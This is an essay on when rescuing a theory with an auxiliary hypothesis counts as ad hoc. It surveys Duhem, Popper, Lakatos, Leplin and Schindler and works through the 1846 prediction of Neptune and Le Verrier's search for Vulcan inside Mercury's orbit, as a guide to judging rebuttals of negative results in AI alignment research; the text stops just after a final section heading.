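# Neptune, Vulcan and other historical rescues of theories as guides to judging alignment rebuttals

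## What is an auxiliary hypothesis, and when is one called ad hoc?

When a scientific prediction fails, the theory behind it may not be what is wrong. The prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments, distances, the number of objects involved and much else, and anyone who wants to keep the theory can replace one of those assumptions instead. Sometimes this works very well. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because they doubted the list of known planets before they doubted Newton's law of gravitation. Thirteen years later, the same reasoning about Mercury led them to look for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Philosophers of science have long argued over how to tell a sensible replacement from a mere excuse, which they usually call *ad hoc*, Latin for "for this".

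The *core claim* is the theory or method that its defenders want to keep. An *auxiliary hypothesis* is any further assumption they need to derive a prediction from it. An *anomaly* is an observation that conflicts with what the core claim and its auxiliary hypotheses together predict. A *rescue* keeps the core claim by changing or adding an auxiliary hypothesis.

### What follows from a failed prediction

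Write T for the core claim, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the predicted observation. The prediction has the form

(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If O does not occur, the conjunction on the left is false. It follows only that at least one of its members, T or one of the A's, is false.

Suppose a commuter believes T, that a bus leaves her stop at 8:10 every morning. One morning she arrives when her watch reads 8:05, waits until 8:20 and sees no bus. She expected one because she believed T and also assumed that her watch was right, the stop was open and it was not a public holiday. She can keep T by blaming the watch, then compare the watch with a phone. That comparison is an *independent test*, meaning a check on a rescue that does not rely on the anomaly the rescue was invented to explain. If she instead decides that the bus passed without her noticing, she may have no way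 to check.

Tests in physics have the same structure but rely on more assumptions. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, gives the example of testing Newton's law of gravitation against the motion of the Moon. For this test, physicists need the Moon's distance from the Earth and from the Sun, and to calculate those distances they assume, among other things, that light travels in straight lines.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of this point in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book on physical theory. His example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in a ray of polarised light run parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.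 But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that if potential energy measures brightness instead, Neumann's proposition is consistent with the experiment. Duhem compared a physicist whose theory has failed to a doctor, who has to infer an ailment from disorders of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect every wheel.

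The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further than Duhem, extending the argument from physics to all beliefs, including the laws of logic. Quine held that one can keep any statement true "come what may" by adjusting enough of the others, and that no statement is safe from revision. Philosophers often combine the two views as "the Duhem–Quine thesis", but Duhem claimed less. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by making changes elsewhere. Duhem's weaker claim is the one that matters for judging a rescue. The failed prediction alone does not show where the error is, though other evidence may.

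Anomalies also differ in how strongly they count against the core claim. Bamford (1989) argues in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* that a failed prediction need not count against a theory, even at first sight, because that depends on what else went into the prediction. If the commuter has never checked her watch, she assumed it was accurate for convenience, with no particular reason to believe it, so a missing bus is poor evidence against the timetable.

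So logic permits either rescuing the core claim or giving it up. Duhem thought the choice was a matter of "good sense", the judgement of an experienced and impartial physicist. He admitted that good sense is vague and that in a long quarrel each camp claims to have it. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another, and gave up only when Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Even then, Duhem says, pure logic did not compel Biot to give up. Quine's answer was that people prefer to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep things simple. That is true, but it doesn't help much when the two sides disagree about whether a rescue is simple or desperate. The accounts of ad hocness below try to replace good sense with something more definite.

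### Negative results and rebuttals in AI alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Much of it consists of proposing and testing methods for training models, inspecting their internal workings or monitoring their output. The core claim is then that the method does its job. To test that claim, researchers must choose a model, a data set, a training budget and a score. Each choice adds an auxiliary hypothesis, such as that the model is large enough for the method to work, or that the score measures how well the method does the job.

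A *negative result* is a study in which a method or claim does worse than its proponents expected, for instance by doing no better than a technique that needs far fewer resources. The proponents' answer is a *rebuttal*. Some rebuttals point out a plain mistake in the study, and some concede the point and narrow the claim. Others are rescues like the astronomers', such as "the method is sound, but the model was too small". A reader of such a rescue faces Duhem's problem, often with auxiliary hypotheses that nobody has yet tested separately.

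### The main accounts of "ad hoc"

People ordinarily call a hypothesis ad hoc when they think its author introduced it only to save a theory. Schindler points out in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that this describes the author's motives without explaining what is wrong with the hypothesis. Scott gives a good example against judging by motive. Kevin and Brian share the same evidence and background and propose the same hypothesis to save the same theory. Kevin does it because he sees that the hypothesis will predict other phenomena, and Brian does it because the President likes the theory and will fund anyone who saves it. If motives decided whether a hypothesis was ad hoc, the same hypothesis would be ad hoc when Brian proposed it but not when Kevin did. Proponents of an alignment method nearly always have a stake in it, so if that were enough to disqualify a rebuttal, hardly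 any would be acceptable.

Karl Popper, who did most to spread the term, looked at testability instead. *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism* (Friederich, Harlander and Karaca, 2014) quotes his 1974 definition, on which a conjecture is ad hoc if it serves to explain a particular difficulty and cannot be tested independently. Popper valued theories for the ways observation could prove them wrong. A rescue that entails only the troublesome observation leaves the theory with one fewer way to fail, so an acceptable rescue has to add testable content.

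It is doubtful that loss of content is the real trouble with ad hoc amendments. Suppose people discover that bread from one region of France does not nourish, and amend "bread nourishes" to exclude it. Schindler, following Bamford and Barnes, does not accept that the amended claim is less testable. Bamford adds that a reduction in content is not a defect, which seems right. If the commuter learns that the 8:10 does not run on public holidays, her claim improves even though it now covers fewer days.

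Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium, the ether, but an experiment by Michelson and Morley showed no sign of the Earth's motion through it. Lorentz and FitzGerald kept the ether by supposing that bodies contract slightly in the direction of their motion. Popper used this contraction as his own example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. In 1959 Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it had a further consequence, which an experiment by Kennedy and Thorndike had refuted, and Popper conceded the point.

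Grünbaum starts from that correction in his own 1976 account. An ad hoc hypothesis can have independent consequences, but they lack support at the time someone calls it ad hoc, either because nobody has gathered the evidence yet or because the evidence went against them. The label can therefore stop applying later if the theory makes the right kind of empirical progress. Awkwardly, an untested rescue and a refuted one get the same label, although any sensible judge would treat them very differently.

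Scholars also disagree about whether a hypothesis stops being ad hoc once it succeeds. The Higgs mechanism is the part of the standard model of particle physics that accounts for the masses of elementary particles. Physicists had called it ad hoc, partly because it has many *free parameters*, quantities that a hypothesis leaves open and that physicists can adjust to fit the data (one physicist counted 13). In 2012 experimenters at CERN observed a particle with the predicted properties. Friederich and colleagues think the mechanism then stopped being ad hoc, though they grant that most of the old complaints still stand. Schindler replies that if those complaints still stand, the mechanism is still ad hoc. They disagree partly about what "ad hoc" means, but both sides agree that the mechanism now has independent support and that its parameters remain unexplained. A judge could record both facts.

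Imre Lakatos judged a whole series of changes at once. A research programme, in his sense, is a core claim plus the successive auxiliary hypotheses that its defenders build around it. The programme is *progressive* if the changes predict new facts and observers confirm some of them. Otherwise it is *degenerating*. If a commuter's bus fails to appear three days running, and she blames her watch the first time, roadworks the second and the driver the third, her programme is degenerating even if no single excuse is absurd. Lakatos also distinguished three senses of ad hoc, which Schindler reports in a footnote: the change makes no new predictions; it makes some but none has come true; or it does not belong to the programme's "positive heuristic", its plan for developing the theory.

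The usual objection is that Lakatos set no deadline. He allowed that a degenerating programme may recover, so its defenders can always ask for more time, and Paul Feyerabend complained that nobody can use such a standard to decide when to stop. The term "new fact" also needs careful definition. Schindler borrows an example from Barnes about a creationist who explains awkward fossils as God's playful writing in stone. If the explanation covers all fossils, then every newly found fossil is a successful prediction. Schindler sympathises with the reply that evidence must differ in kind from the original anomaly to count as independent support. I agree with that reply, because without the requirement confirmations would be trivially easy to get.

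Jarrett Leplin (1975) wrote the most detailed account. He gives five conditions, each necessary, which together suffice to make a rescue H of a theory T ad hoc after an observation E:

- E conflicts with T alone, and does not conflict with T once H is added.
- E is evidence for H, but no other available result is. H has no application in T's domain apart from E, and no independent theoretical support.
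- There are not sufficient grounds for holding that H is true, nor for holding that it is false.
- H is consistent with accepted theory and with the essential propositions of T.
- T faces other problems that there is good reason to connect with E. Together they indicate that T is not fundamental, none of them has a satisfactory solution until that is put right, and solving one would help with the rest.

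Schindler counts about a dozen conditions in Leplin's definition once the sub-clauses are included. The third condition implies that when we call a rescue ad hoc in Leplin's sense, we are saying that its truth is an open question, which people who use the word as an insult tend to miss. The fifth causes the most difficulty, because it implies that a theory with a single anomaly and no other troubles could never receive an ad hoc rescue, however feeble the rescue was. Schindler sees no reason to rule such cases out. Friederich and colleagues add that terms like "good reason" and "satisfactory" leave a lot to the judge.

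Schindler's own account drops the demand for further evidence and requires theoretical reasons instead. A hypothesis introduced to save T from E is ad hoc if E is evidence for it and it coheres neither with T nor with accepted background theories. Coherence requires T or the background theories to give a good reason to believe the hypothesis rather than its denial, which is more than consistency. The reason can be a deduction, an explanation or the elimination of alternatives, and the theory that supplies it must itself have empirical support. Coherence comes in degrees, so ad hocness does too. Scott's version is stricter because she requires the core of the theory, together with its auxiliaries and the evidence, to entail the new hypothesis.

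Schindler's definition is weak on how much of the reason for a hypothesis may come from the anomaly it explains. He doesn't count the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc, because Newtonian mechanics gave good reason to expect another planet, *given* the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody could see this shift, so Copernicus supposed that the stars were much farther away than people thought. Given the missing shift, his theory gave good reason to believe that too. Yet Schindler calls this rescue ad hoc because it clashed with the background theories of the time. His formal definition requires that a hypothesis cohere with neither the theory it rescues nor the background theories, but here he seems to accept a clash with the background theories alone.

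Christopher Hunt (2012) would drop the word. He argues that every hypothesis has some purpose, so having one is no fault. In his view, scientists apply the label according to their aesthetic sense and withdraw it when later data support the hypothesis, and in the end there are "only hypotheses—full stop". His opponents' disagreements help his case. Schindler counts Max Planck's quantum of energy as an ad hoc hypothesis that turned out to be fruitful, while Scott denies that it was ad hoc because Planck had no other choice. Schindler replies to Hunt that without some such distinction, scientists could patch any theory at will and nobody would have grounds to object. Friederich and colleagues reply that the physicists who complained about the Higgs mechanism had reasons that can be stated, such as the fine-tuning of its parameters. Hunt may well be right that the word should go, but that would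 not refute those reasons.

The accounts also differ in when a judge can apply them. The *scoring date* is the date of judgement, and the judge may use only what people knew by then.

| Account | What a judge looks at | Can the judge answer on the day of the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Whether the rescue has testable consequences beyond the anomaly | Yes |
| Lakatos | Whether the series of changes predicts new facts, and whether observers have confirmed any | Only the part about predictions |
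| Grünbaum | The evidence so far for the rescue's further consequences | Yes, but the answer may change |
| Leplin | Other evidence, other uses and theoretical support for the rescue, and the theory's other problems | Partly; the fifth condition calls for foresight about solutions |
| Schindler | Whether the theory or accepted background theories give a good reason to believe the rescue | Yes |
| Hunt | The hypothesis on its merits, with no separate question of ad hocness | Yes |

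In *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology*, Beyne and Marinoni (2026) respond to Hunt by replacing the yes-or-no label with a scale. They would rate a hypothesis, at a given time, by how many other phenomena and theories it connects with. A hypothesis that serves a single explanatory purpose ranks lowest, a "coherent" one ranks higher and a "theoretical cornerstone" ranks highest. They also take seriously Carl Hempel's warning that it is easy to dismiss a past suggestion as ad hoc with hindsight but hard to judge a contemporary one. They illustrate this with Neptune and Vulcan, both proposed by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. While the two planets were still hypotheses, they write, both had the same standing, and nobody in Le Verrier's position could have told the great prediction from the ad hoc excuse. This claim can be checked against the historical record of what astronomers knew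 in 1846 and 1859.

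## How did an unseen planet rescue Newton's law in 1846?

In 1846 the core claim was Newton's law of gravitation, and the anomaly was the motion of Uranus. After William Herschel discovered the planet in March 1781, astronomers searched earlier records and found that several observers had seen it and mistaken it for a star. Bamford counts at least 17 such sightings, the earliest from 1690, that were available to the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard when he took up the problem in 1820. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, so Bouvard had positions covering about one and a half orbits.

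If Uranus and the Sun were alone, Uranus would follow the same ellipse forever under Newton's law. Jupiter and Saturn are heavy enough to pull it noticeably off that ellipse, and astronomers call such deviations perturbations. Predicting Uranus's path therefore required the ellipse, the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn, and the easily overlooked auxiliary hypothesis that nothing else was pulling on it.

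Bouvard could find no ellipse that fitted both the old and new positions, so he threw out the old ones and in 1821 published tables that matched the rest to within 9 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across.) But in 1832 George Airy, later Astronomer Royal and head of the Greenwich observatory, reported that Uranus was 30 arcseconds behind its tabulated place, and by 1844 it was 120 arcseconds behind. Krajnović (2020), in *John Couch Adams*, gives a smaller maximum of 60 arcseconds, but he puts the accuracy of the observations at better than 5 arcseconds, so either figure was far larger than the observational error.

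We now know that one planet is enough to explain this. *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo, 2024) simulates Neptune's effect on Uranus, and the result agrees with the half-minute error of 1832 and its later growth. Astronomers at the time had several other explanations to consider.

### The rival explanations

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it by 1846 |
|---|---|---|
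| The old observations were bad | No ellipse fitted both old and new positions | Four good observers would all have had to blunder only when they happened to look at Uranus, and the new positions soon disagreed with the tables too |
| A thin fluid in space slowed Uranus down | Uranus was falling behind | Nobody saw such an effect elsewhere in the solar system, where it should have been easier to notice |
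| A comet hit Uranus around 1781 | It would explain why old and new positions needed different ellipses | No single ellipse fitted even the new positions |
| Uranus had a heavy moon | A moon would pull on it | Observers should have seen so large a moon, and its pull would not have produced errors of this kind |
| Gravity departed from Newton's law at great distances | Uranus was the most distant planet known | Nobody had a modified law that worked |
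| An unknown planet lay beyond Uranus | Uranus itself had escaped recognition until 1781 | Nobody had seen one |

Only the change in gravity required giving up the core claim. Airy was open to such a change, and the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel worked on a version in which Saturn attracts Uranus and the Sun with different strengths. Krajnović reports that Bessel concluded it did not work. Lahav and Massimi (2014) say in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* that experiments had refuted the idea and that astronomers had dropped it by the 1840s.

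Le Verrier's reason for keeping Newton's law was its track record. In a June 1846 paper, quoted in Laskar's *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), he wrote that people had blamed the law for unexplained irregularities before, and closer study of the facts had always shown them wrong. He would change the law only as a last resort, once he had exhausted the other causes. This is a sensible induction, but it is not evidence that the law holds at the distance of Uranus, and it later misled him about Mercury.

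Astronomers also narrowed down where the planet could be by elimination. A planet near Saturn would have disturbed Saturn, which showed no sign of it. A planet very far beyond Uranus would have needed so much mass to move Uranus that it would have disturbed Saturn as well. That left a region beyond Uranus, but not too far beyond it. According to Bamford, most astronomers who took a public position had come to prefer an outer planet by the late 1830s, but they had no idea where to look for it.

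### From errors in an orbit to a place in the sky

Le Verrier began working on Uranus in the summer of 1845 at the urging of François Arago, the leading figure in French astronomy. His calculations fill about 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his own hand.

1. He recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. This removed much of the error in Bouvard's tables but left more than 40 arcseconds in 1845.
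2. He reworked the old sightings and chose 262 modern ones. He then showed that no ellipse fitted them, even if he distributed the errors of observation as favourably as possible.
3. He supposed that there was one more planet, moving in the plane of the Earth's orbit, at twice the distance of Uranus from the Sun.
4. He solved for the planet's mass, its position on a given date, how elongated its orbit was and which way the long axis pointed.
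5. He then let the distance vary too, and settled on 36.154 astronomical units (an astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

The distance in the third step came from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets:

distance in AU = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus has n = 0, the Earth has n = 1, and so on outwards. The rule gives 19.6 for Uranus, whose true distance is 19.2, and it had also fitted Ceres, a small body discovered between Mars and Jupiter in 1801. For the next planet after Uranus it gives 38.8. Arago said after the discovery that the rule had no theoretical foundation. Le Verrier used it because he needed a starting value for the distance. A light planet close to Uranus and a heavier one farther off can have much the same effect, so the errors alone do not easily separate mass from distance.

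The fourth step hides a complication. Earlier astronomers had fitted the ellipse of Uranus to positions that the unknown planet had already disturbed, so the ellipse was wrong as well. Le Verrier had to correct it at the same time as he looked for the planet. For each observation, made at time t, he had an equation of this form:

observed position − calculated position = (effect at t of correcting Uranus's ellipse) + m × (effect at t of an outer planet of unit mass)

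Here m is the planet's mass. In the plane of the orbits, the ellipse of Uranus needs four corrections. Once the new planet's distance is fixed, four more quantities describe it, for a total of eight unknowns. Eight equations are enough in principle, but only if the observations are far apart in time. Over a few years, an outer planet's pull looks like a slow drift, which a small change to the ellipse of Uranus could also explain.

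Over decades, the drift changes direction. Uranus moves faster than any planet outside it, so it eventually overtakes the outer planet, which pulls it forward before that point and back afterwards. As Bamford points out, Uranus overtook Neptune at about the time Bouvard was preparing his tables, so Bouvard fitted an ellipse to years in which Neptune was speeding Uranus up and used it to predict years in which Neptune was slowing it down. This is why the tables failed so quickly. The reversal also reveals the direction of the unseen planet, because the two planets lie in the same direction from the Sun when the pull changes from forward to backward, and astronomers knew where Uranus was.

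On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier presented an orbit and a position for the unseen planet. Including it reduced the errors in Uranus's predicted position to a few arcseconds for both old and new observations. That was encouraging, but a theory with eight or nine adjustable numbers should fit fairly well.

Airy proposed a better test before the discovery. In 1838 he had shown that the tables also gave the wrong distance of Uranus from the Sun, which is much harder to measure than its direction. In June 1846 he asked Le Verrier whether the unseen planet would account for that error too. Le Verrier replied two days later that it did. Airy was impressed and decided that someone should look for the planet.

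### The night of 23 September

Le Verrier wrote on 18 September to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on the 23rd, and Galle began searching for the planet that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. Le Verrier had predicted that the planet would show a disc about 3.3 arcseconds wide, whereas a star is only a point of light. According to Krajnović, Galle and d'Arrest first looked for a disc, using an ordinary star atlas, and failed. They then checked whether any of the Berlin Academy's new star charts covered the area, and found one that did in the director's office, waiting for the observatory to send it out.

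A good chart made the search simple, because any object in the sky that was missing from the chart was a candidate. Kent (2011), in *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*, says the search took less than an hour. When Galle described a star of the eighth magnitude, too faint for the naked eye, d'Arrest called out that it was not on the map, and by the following night the object had moved.

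Le Verrier had predicted a longitude, measured from the Sun, of 326°32′, and the observed value was 327°24′. The error was 52 arcminutes, a little under two widths of the full Moon. A random guess along the belt of sky where the planets move would land within one degree of the planet about once in 180 tries. Le Verrier had put the uncertainty of his June prediction at about 10 degrees.

John Couch Adams, a young mathematician at Cambridge, had independently reached a similar answer. In 1843 he tried a circular orbit at the Titius–Bode distance, and by the autumn of 1845 he had an elongated one, which he left in a note for Airy and did not publish. Airy later saw that Adams's and Le Verrier's predicted positions agreed to within a few degrees, which helped persuade him that a search was worthwhile. The agreement is good evidence that the method gives a fairly stable direction, but weaker evidence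 for the assumptions, because Adams and Le Verrier shared most of them. Adams was also less consistent than the story usually suggests. The positions he gave the Cambridge observers in 1846 differed by up to 20 degrees.

### Was it a "happy accident"?

Once astronomers could follow Neptune, they could calculate its real orbit. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory searched old catalogues and found that the French astronomer Joseph Lalande had recorded it as a star in May 1795. This gave Walker half a century of motion to work from, and in February 1847 he published a nearly circular orbit. Neptune's mean distance from the Sun is about 30 AU, well outside the range of 35.04 to 37.90 AU that Le Verrier had claimed it had to lie in.

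Le Verrier and Adams also overestimated Neptune's mass, which is about 17 times Earth's. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), a review of the search for a further planet, lists Le Verrier's prediction as 36 Earth masses at 36 AU and Adams's as 50 Earth masses at 37 AU.

In March 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet described by Le Verrier's theory and that "its discovery by Galle must be regarded as a happy accident". Edward Everett, the president of Harvard, asked him not to announce anything so improbable. Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was even more improbable.

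Peirce's claim drew much indignation. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called it a "monstrous assertion" and thought it did the public a disservice. Adams said that Peirce did not fully understand how perturbations work. But Airy conceded that Peirce had shown Le Verrier's orbit to be incorrect, and Carl Friedrich Gauss also viewed the American work favourably.

Peirce was right about the orbit but wrong to infer that the discovery was an accident, because the observations of Uranus never fixed the whole orbit. Neptune pulled hardest on Uranus in the decades around the overtaking, when the two planets were closest. Any solution that fitted Uranus had to put the unseen planet in roughly the right place during those decades, but could be wrong about the rest of its 165-year orbit. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), also by Krajnović, cites André Danjon's 1946 demonstration that, for this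 reason, both Adams and Le Verrier had to construct orbits that came close to Neptune's.

Le Verrier's published figures give his planet an elongated orbit, and Kepler's laws put it nearest the Sun, at about 32 AU, around 1826. A planet moves fastest when it is nearest the Sun. Between 1822 and 1847 his planet would have moved through about 51 degrees, compared with about 55 for the real Neptune. On a circular orbit at 36 AU, it would have covered only about 41 degrees. The elongation therefore largely made up for the overly large starting distance during those years, and the planet's excess mass helped to make up for the small remaining excess in distance.

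According to *The contrivance of Neptune*, Peirce at first held that Neptune was not responsible for the errors in the predicted motion of Uranus, but Kent reports that he thought it could be, if somebody redid the calculation with a more probable distance. Once he had worked out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton, he announced that Neptune did account for the motion of Uranus, including the sighting of 1690, which both predictions had fitted worst. I think this was a stricter test of the rescue than Galle's observation, which showed that there was a planet in about the right direction. Triton gave Neptune's mass independently of Uranus, and the sightings since 1795 gave its orbit, so Peirce could no longer adjust the mass or the distance. Le Verrier was badly overconfident about his limits on the distance, but the hypothesis that an outer planet caused the errors passed both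 tests.

### How little anyone knew about the space beyond Uranus

Newton's law was not in serious danger from the motion of Uranus, because it had a great deal of evidence behind it from elsewhere. Popper described the motion as an apparent refutation of the law, but Bamford's main purpose in studying the case is to show that it was not even that. Astronomers had assumed, with almost no evidence, that Jupiter and Saturn were the only planets noticeably disturbing Uranus. They did so because they needed some list of forces to calculate with and had no particular reason to add to it.

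Bamford supports this by asking how likely it was that someone would already have found an outer planet by chance. He thinks the probability was low, for reasons that come mostly from how astronomers worked:

- Observers who measured star positions kept the telescope fixed and let the stars drift past. Tobias Mayer, one of those who recorded Uranus as a star, measured about a hundred stars that evening in under three and a half hours. He had no chance of seeing one of them move.
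- The telescopes that recorded Uranus before 1781 were too poor to show its disc, and an outer planet would probably look smaller and fainter.
- Hunters for minor planets did look for moving objects, but they searched small areas, often away from the belt where a large planet would be. The Berlin charts covered less than half of that belt and were still incomplete in 1846.
- Nobody had planned a search for a planet beyond Uranus before 1845.

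Lalande's observations show how easily astronomers could overlook a planet. He recorded Neptune on 8 and 10 May 1795, got two different positions, discarded the first and marked the second as doubtful. Nobody recognised those sightings until 1847, so a judge in 1846 could not have used them. But Bamford's case does not depend on hindsight, because the judge could have used the old sightings of Uranus, which Bouvard had in 1820. The judge could also have used Bessel's 1824 letter to the Berlin Academy, which complained that existing charts were not good enough for finding new planets.

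He adds a practical reason for trying the planet first. If it existed, it was probably large and bright enough to see through a telescope, so there was an easy and decisive way to confirm it. People who preferred to change the law of gravity had no comparable test. They would also have had to rule out an unseen planet before anyone could trust their new law, which would have meant doing much of Le Verrier's work anyway.

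The argument depends on the date, which Bamford illustrates with a thought experiment from the astronomer W. M. Smart. Suppose Uranus had been half an orbit further back when Herschel found it, and the earlier sightings had never turned up. Uranus and Neptune would then have stayed far apart until the 1870s, and the errors in Uranus's predicted positions would have appeared much later in the century. By 1875 observers with better charts had found more than 150 minor planets, most of them much fainter than Neptune. If they had still found no large planet beyond Uranus, the assumption that none existed would have had real evidence behind it. Bamford thinks that by about 1900 the same errors might then have amounted to an apparent refutation of Newton's law.

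## Why did the same reasoning fail for Mercury?

Le Verrier looked for unseen matter near Mercury because unseen matter had explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. This time there was none to find. The cause was a slight inaccuracy in Newton's law close to the Sun, which nobody knew about in 1859. But several astronomers had spent years watching for a planet crossing in front of the Sun, so they did know something about the space inside Mercury's orbit. It was more like the well-searched sky in Smart's thought experiment than the space beyond Uranus in 1846.

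After Neptune, Le Verrier wanted to apply the same reasoning to the whole solar system. MacTutor's *Le Verrier*, a short biography, quotes his 1847 plan to "put everything in harmony if possible" and, where that failed, to announce that an unknown cause was at work. He expected trouble from Mercury, because he had known since 1843 that its observed motion disagreed with theory.

### The unexplained 38 arcseconds

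Mercury never strays far from the Sun in the sky, so it is hard to observe. The best measurements come from transits, when the planet crosses the Sun's face and an observer can time to within seconds the moment it touches the edge. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how badly the older tables predicted transits. The prediction for 1707 was a day off. In 1786 Lalande's tables were 53 minutes early, and every astronomer in Paris except Delambre gave up before Mercury appeared.

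Le Verrier did much better with the transit of May 1845. Ormsby Mitchel, observing in Cincinnati, saw Mercury touch the Sun within 16 seconds of the time Le Verrier had computed. Mitchel was delighted, but Le Verrier thought the error so serious that he stopped publication of his tables while the printers were setting the type. He returned to Mercury in 1849 and worked on it for another ten years.

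Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward because the pulls of the other planets slowly turn the whole ellipse. Le Verrier calculated that these pulls should move it 527 arcseconds a century, but the observed motion was 38 arcseconds a century greater.

Those 38 arcseconds were a real effect, not an arithmetic error. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the work with transits from 1677 to 1881 and got 43, which is still the accepted figure. Whitmore (2026), in *The Mercury Puzzle*, simulated 500 years of the motion of Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Jupiter and Saturn around the Sun. Under Newton's law alone, Mercury's perihelion moved 524.7 arcseconds a century, close to Le Verrier's 527.

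### How little one number fixes

Le Verrier supposed there was extra matter inside Mercury's orbit. We can see how much he could infer about it from the 38 or 43 arcseconds by considering the simplest case, a single small planet on a circular orbit in the same plane as Mercury's.

Such a planet would go round the Sun several times for every one or two orbits of Mercury. Over decades its pull averages out to that of a thin ring with the same mass. From Mercury, the ring pulls almost as if all its mass were inside the Sun, which merely makes the Sun seem a little heavier. But the match is not exact. To a first approximation the ring also adds a small surplus:

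surplus pull = (3/4) · G · m · aᵢ² / r⁴

Here G is the gravitational constant, m is the planet's mass, aᵢ is the size of its orbit and r is Mercury's distance from the Sun. Under an exact inverse-square pull, Mercury would return to its perihelion after precisely one turn. The surplus fades faster than the inverse square, so Mercury has to go slightly more than one turn, and the perihelion creeps forward. For a nearly circular orbit and a surplus that falls off as 1/r⁴, it creeps forward at Mercury's *mean motion* n (the average angle it covers in a given time) multiplied by the ratio of the surplus to the Sun's pull. If M is the Sun's mass and a the size of Mercury's orbit, this gives

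rate of perihelion shift = (3/4) · n · (m/M) · (aᵢ/a)²

Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, or about 538 million arcseconds. With the rate set to 43 arcseconds a century, the formula requires (m/M)(aᵢ/a)² to be about 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. That fixes only the unseen planet's mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the Sun, so a heavy planet close to the Sun would fit as well as a light one near Mercury. The formula doesn't include the planet's position at any date, because it averages the planet into a ring.

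Whitmore's masses for a planet at four distances agree with this formula. It keeps only the largest term, however. The full expression for a circular inner orbit multiplies the rate by

1 + (15/8)α² + (175/64)α⁴ + …, where α = aᵢ/a

When the inner orbit is half the size of Mercury's, this factor is about 1.7, so the planet can be correspondingly lighter.

| Distance from the Sun (AU) | Mass needed for 43″, first term only (Earth masses) | Mass needed with the higher terms (Earth masses) |
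|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The last row is approximate because Mercury's orbit is quite elongated and brings it within 0.31 AU of the Sun. The elongation increases the first term by about 9 per cent. The higher terms break the exact trade-off between mass and distance, but they don't help to find the planet, because there is still only one measured number for two unknowns.

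Sheehan and Misch note that the new matter also could not noticeably disturb Venus, the Earth or Mercury's nodes, the points where Mercury's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. In the same approximation, matter orbiting in a different plane from Mercury's turns the nodes backwards as fast as it turns the perihelion forwards. So the matter had to lie close to Mercury's plane, or it would have noticeably shifted the nodes.

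Whitmore attributes the different outcomes for Neptune and Vulcan to "physics, not methodology". That is right about the cause, but the method also had far less evidence to work with in Mercury's case. The errors in Uranus's predicted positions had grown and changed direction over many decades, which pointed to one part of the sky. Mercury's perihelion moved forward at a steady rate, which gave much less indication of where to look.

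### Le Verrier's objection to his own planet

Le Verrier announced his result on 12 September 1859 in a letter to Hervé Faye, a colleague at the Paris Academy of Sciences. His report on Mercury, quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, proposed "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets" inside its orbit, and he preferred the group.

His reason was that somebody should already have seen a single planet. He calculated that a planet 0.17 AU from the Sun would need about the mass of Mercury. The formula with its higher terms gives about twice Mercury's modern mass, but Mercury's mass was poorly known then because it has no moon. Such a planet would outshine Mercury, and observers could hardly miss it during a total eclipse, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. It would also pass between the Earth and the Sun. If it were as dense as the Earth, it would then look about 10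 arcseconds wide, much the same as Mercury does in transit.

This is *prior contrary evidence*, meaning evidence against a rescue that already exists when someone proposes it. Here it came from regular observation of the Sun. The German amateur Heinrich Schwabe had looked for such a transit on every clear day from 1826 to 1843, and Edward Herrick at Yale had been checking the Sun twice a day since 1847. Neither found a planet. Even a transit across the middle of the Sun would last only a few hours, so they could have missed some, but missing all of them over so many years would have taken bad luck.

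A ring of small bodies avoided the objection, since each body might be too small to notice. The ring was also harder to test, but Le Verrier still wanted it tested. In the same letter he asked astronomers to examine even the tiniest spots on the Sun, in case one was a body in transit. Faye suggested looking near the Sun during the total eclipse that would cross Spain in July 1860.

### The doctor's black dot

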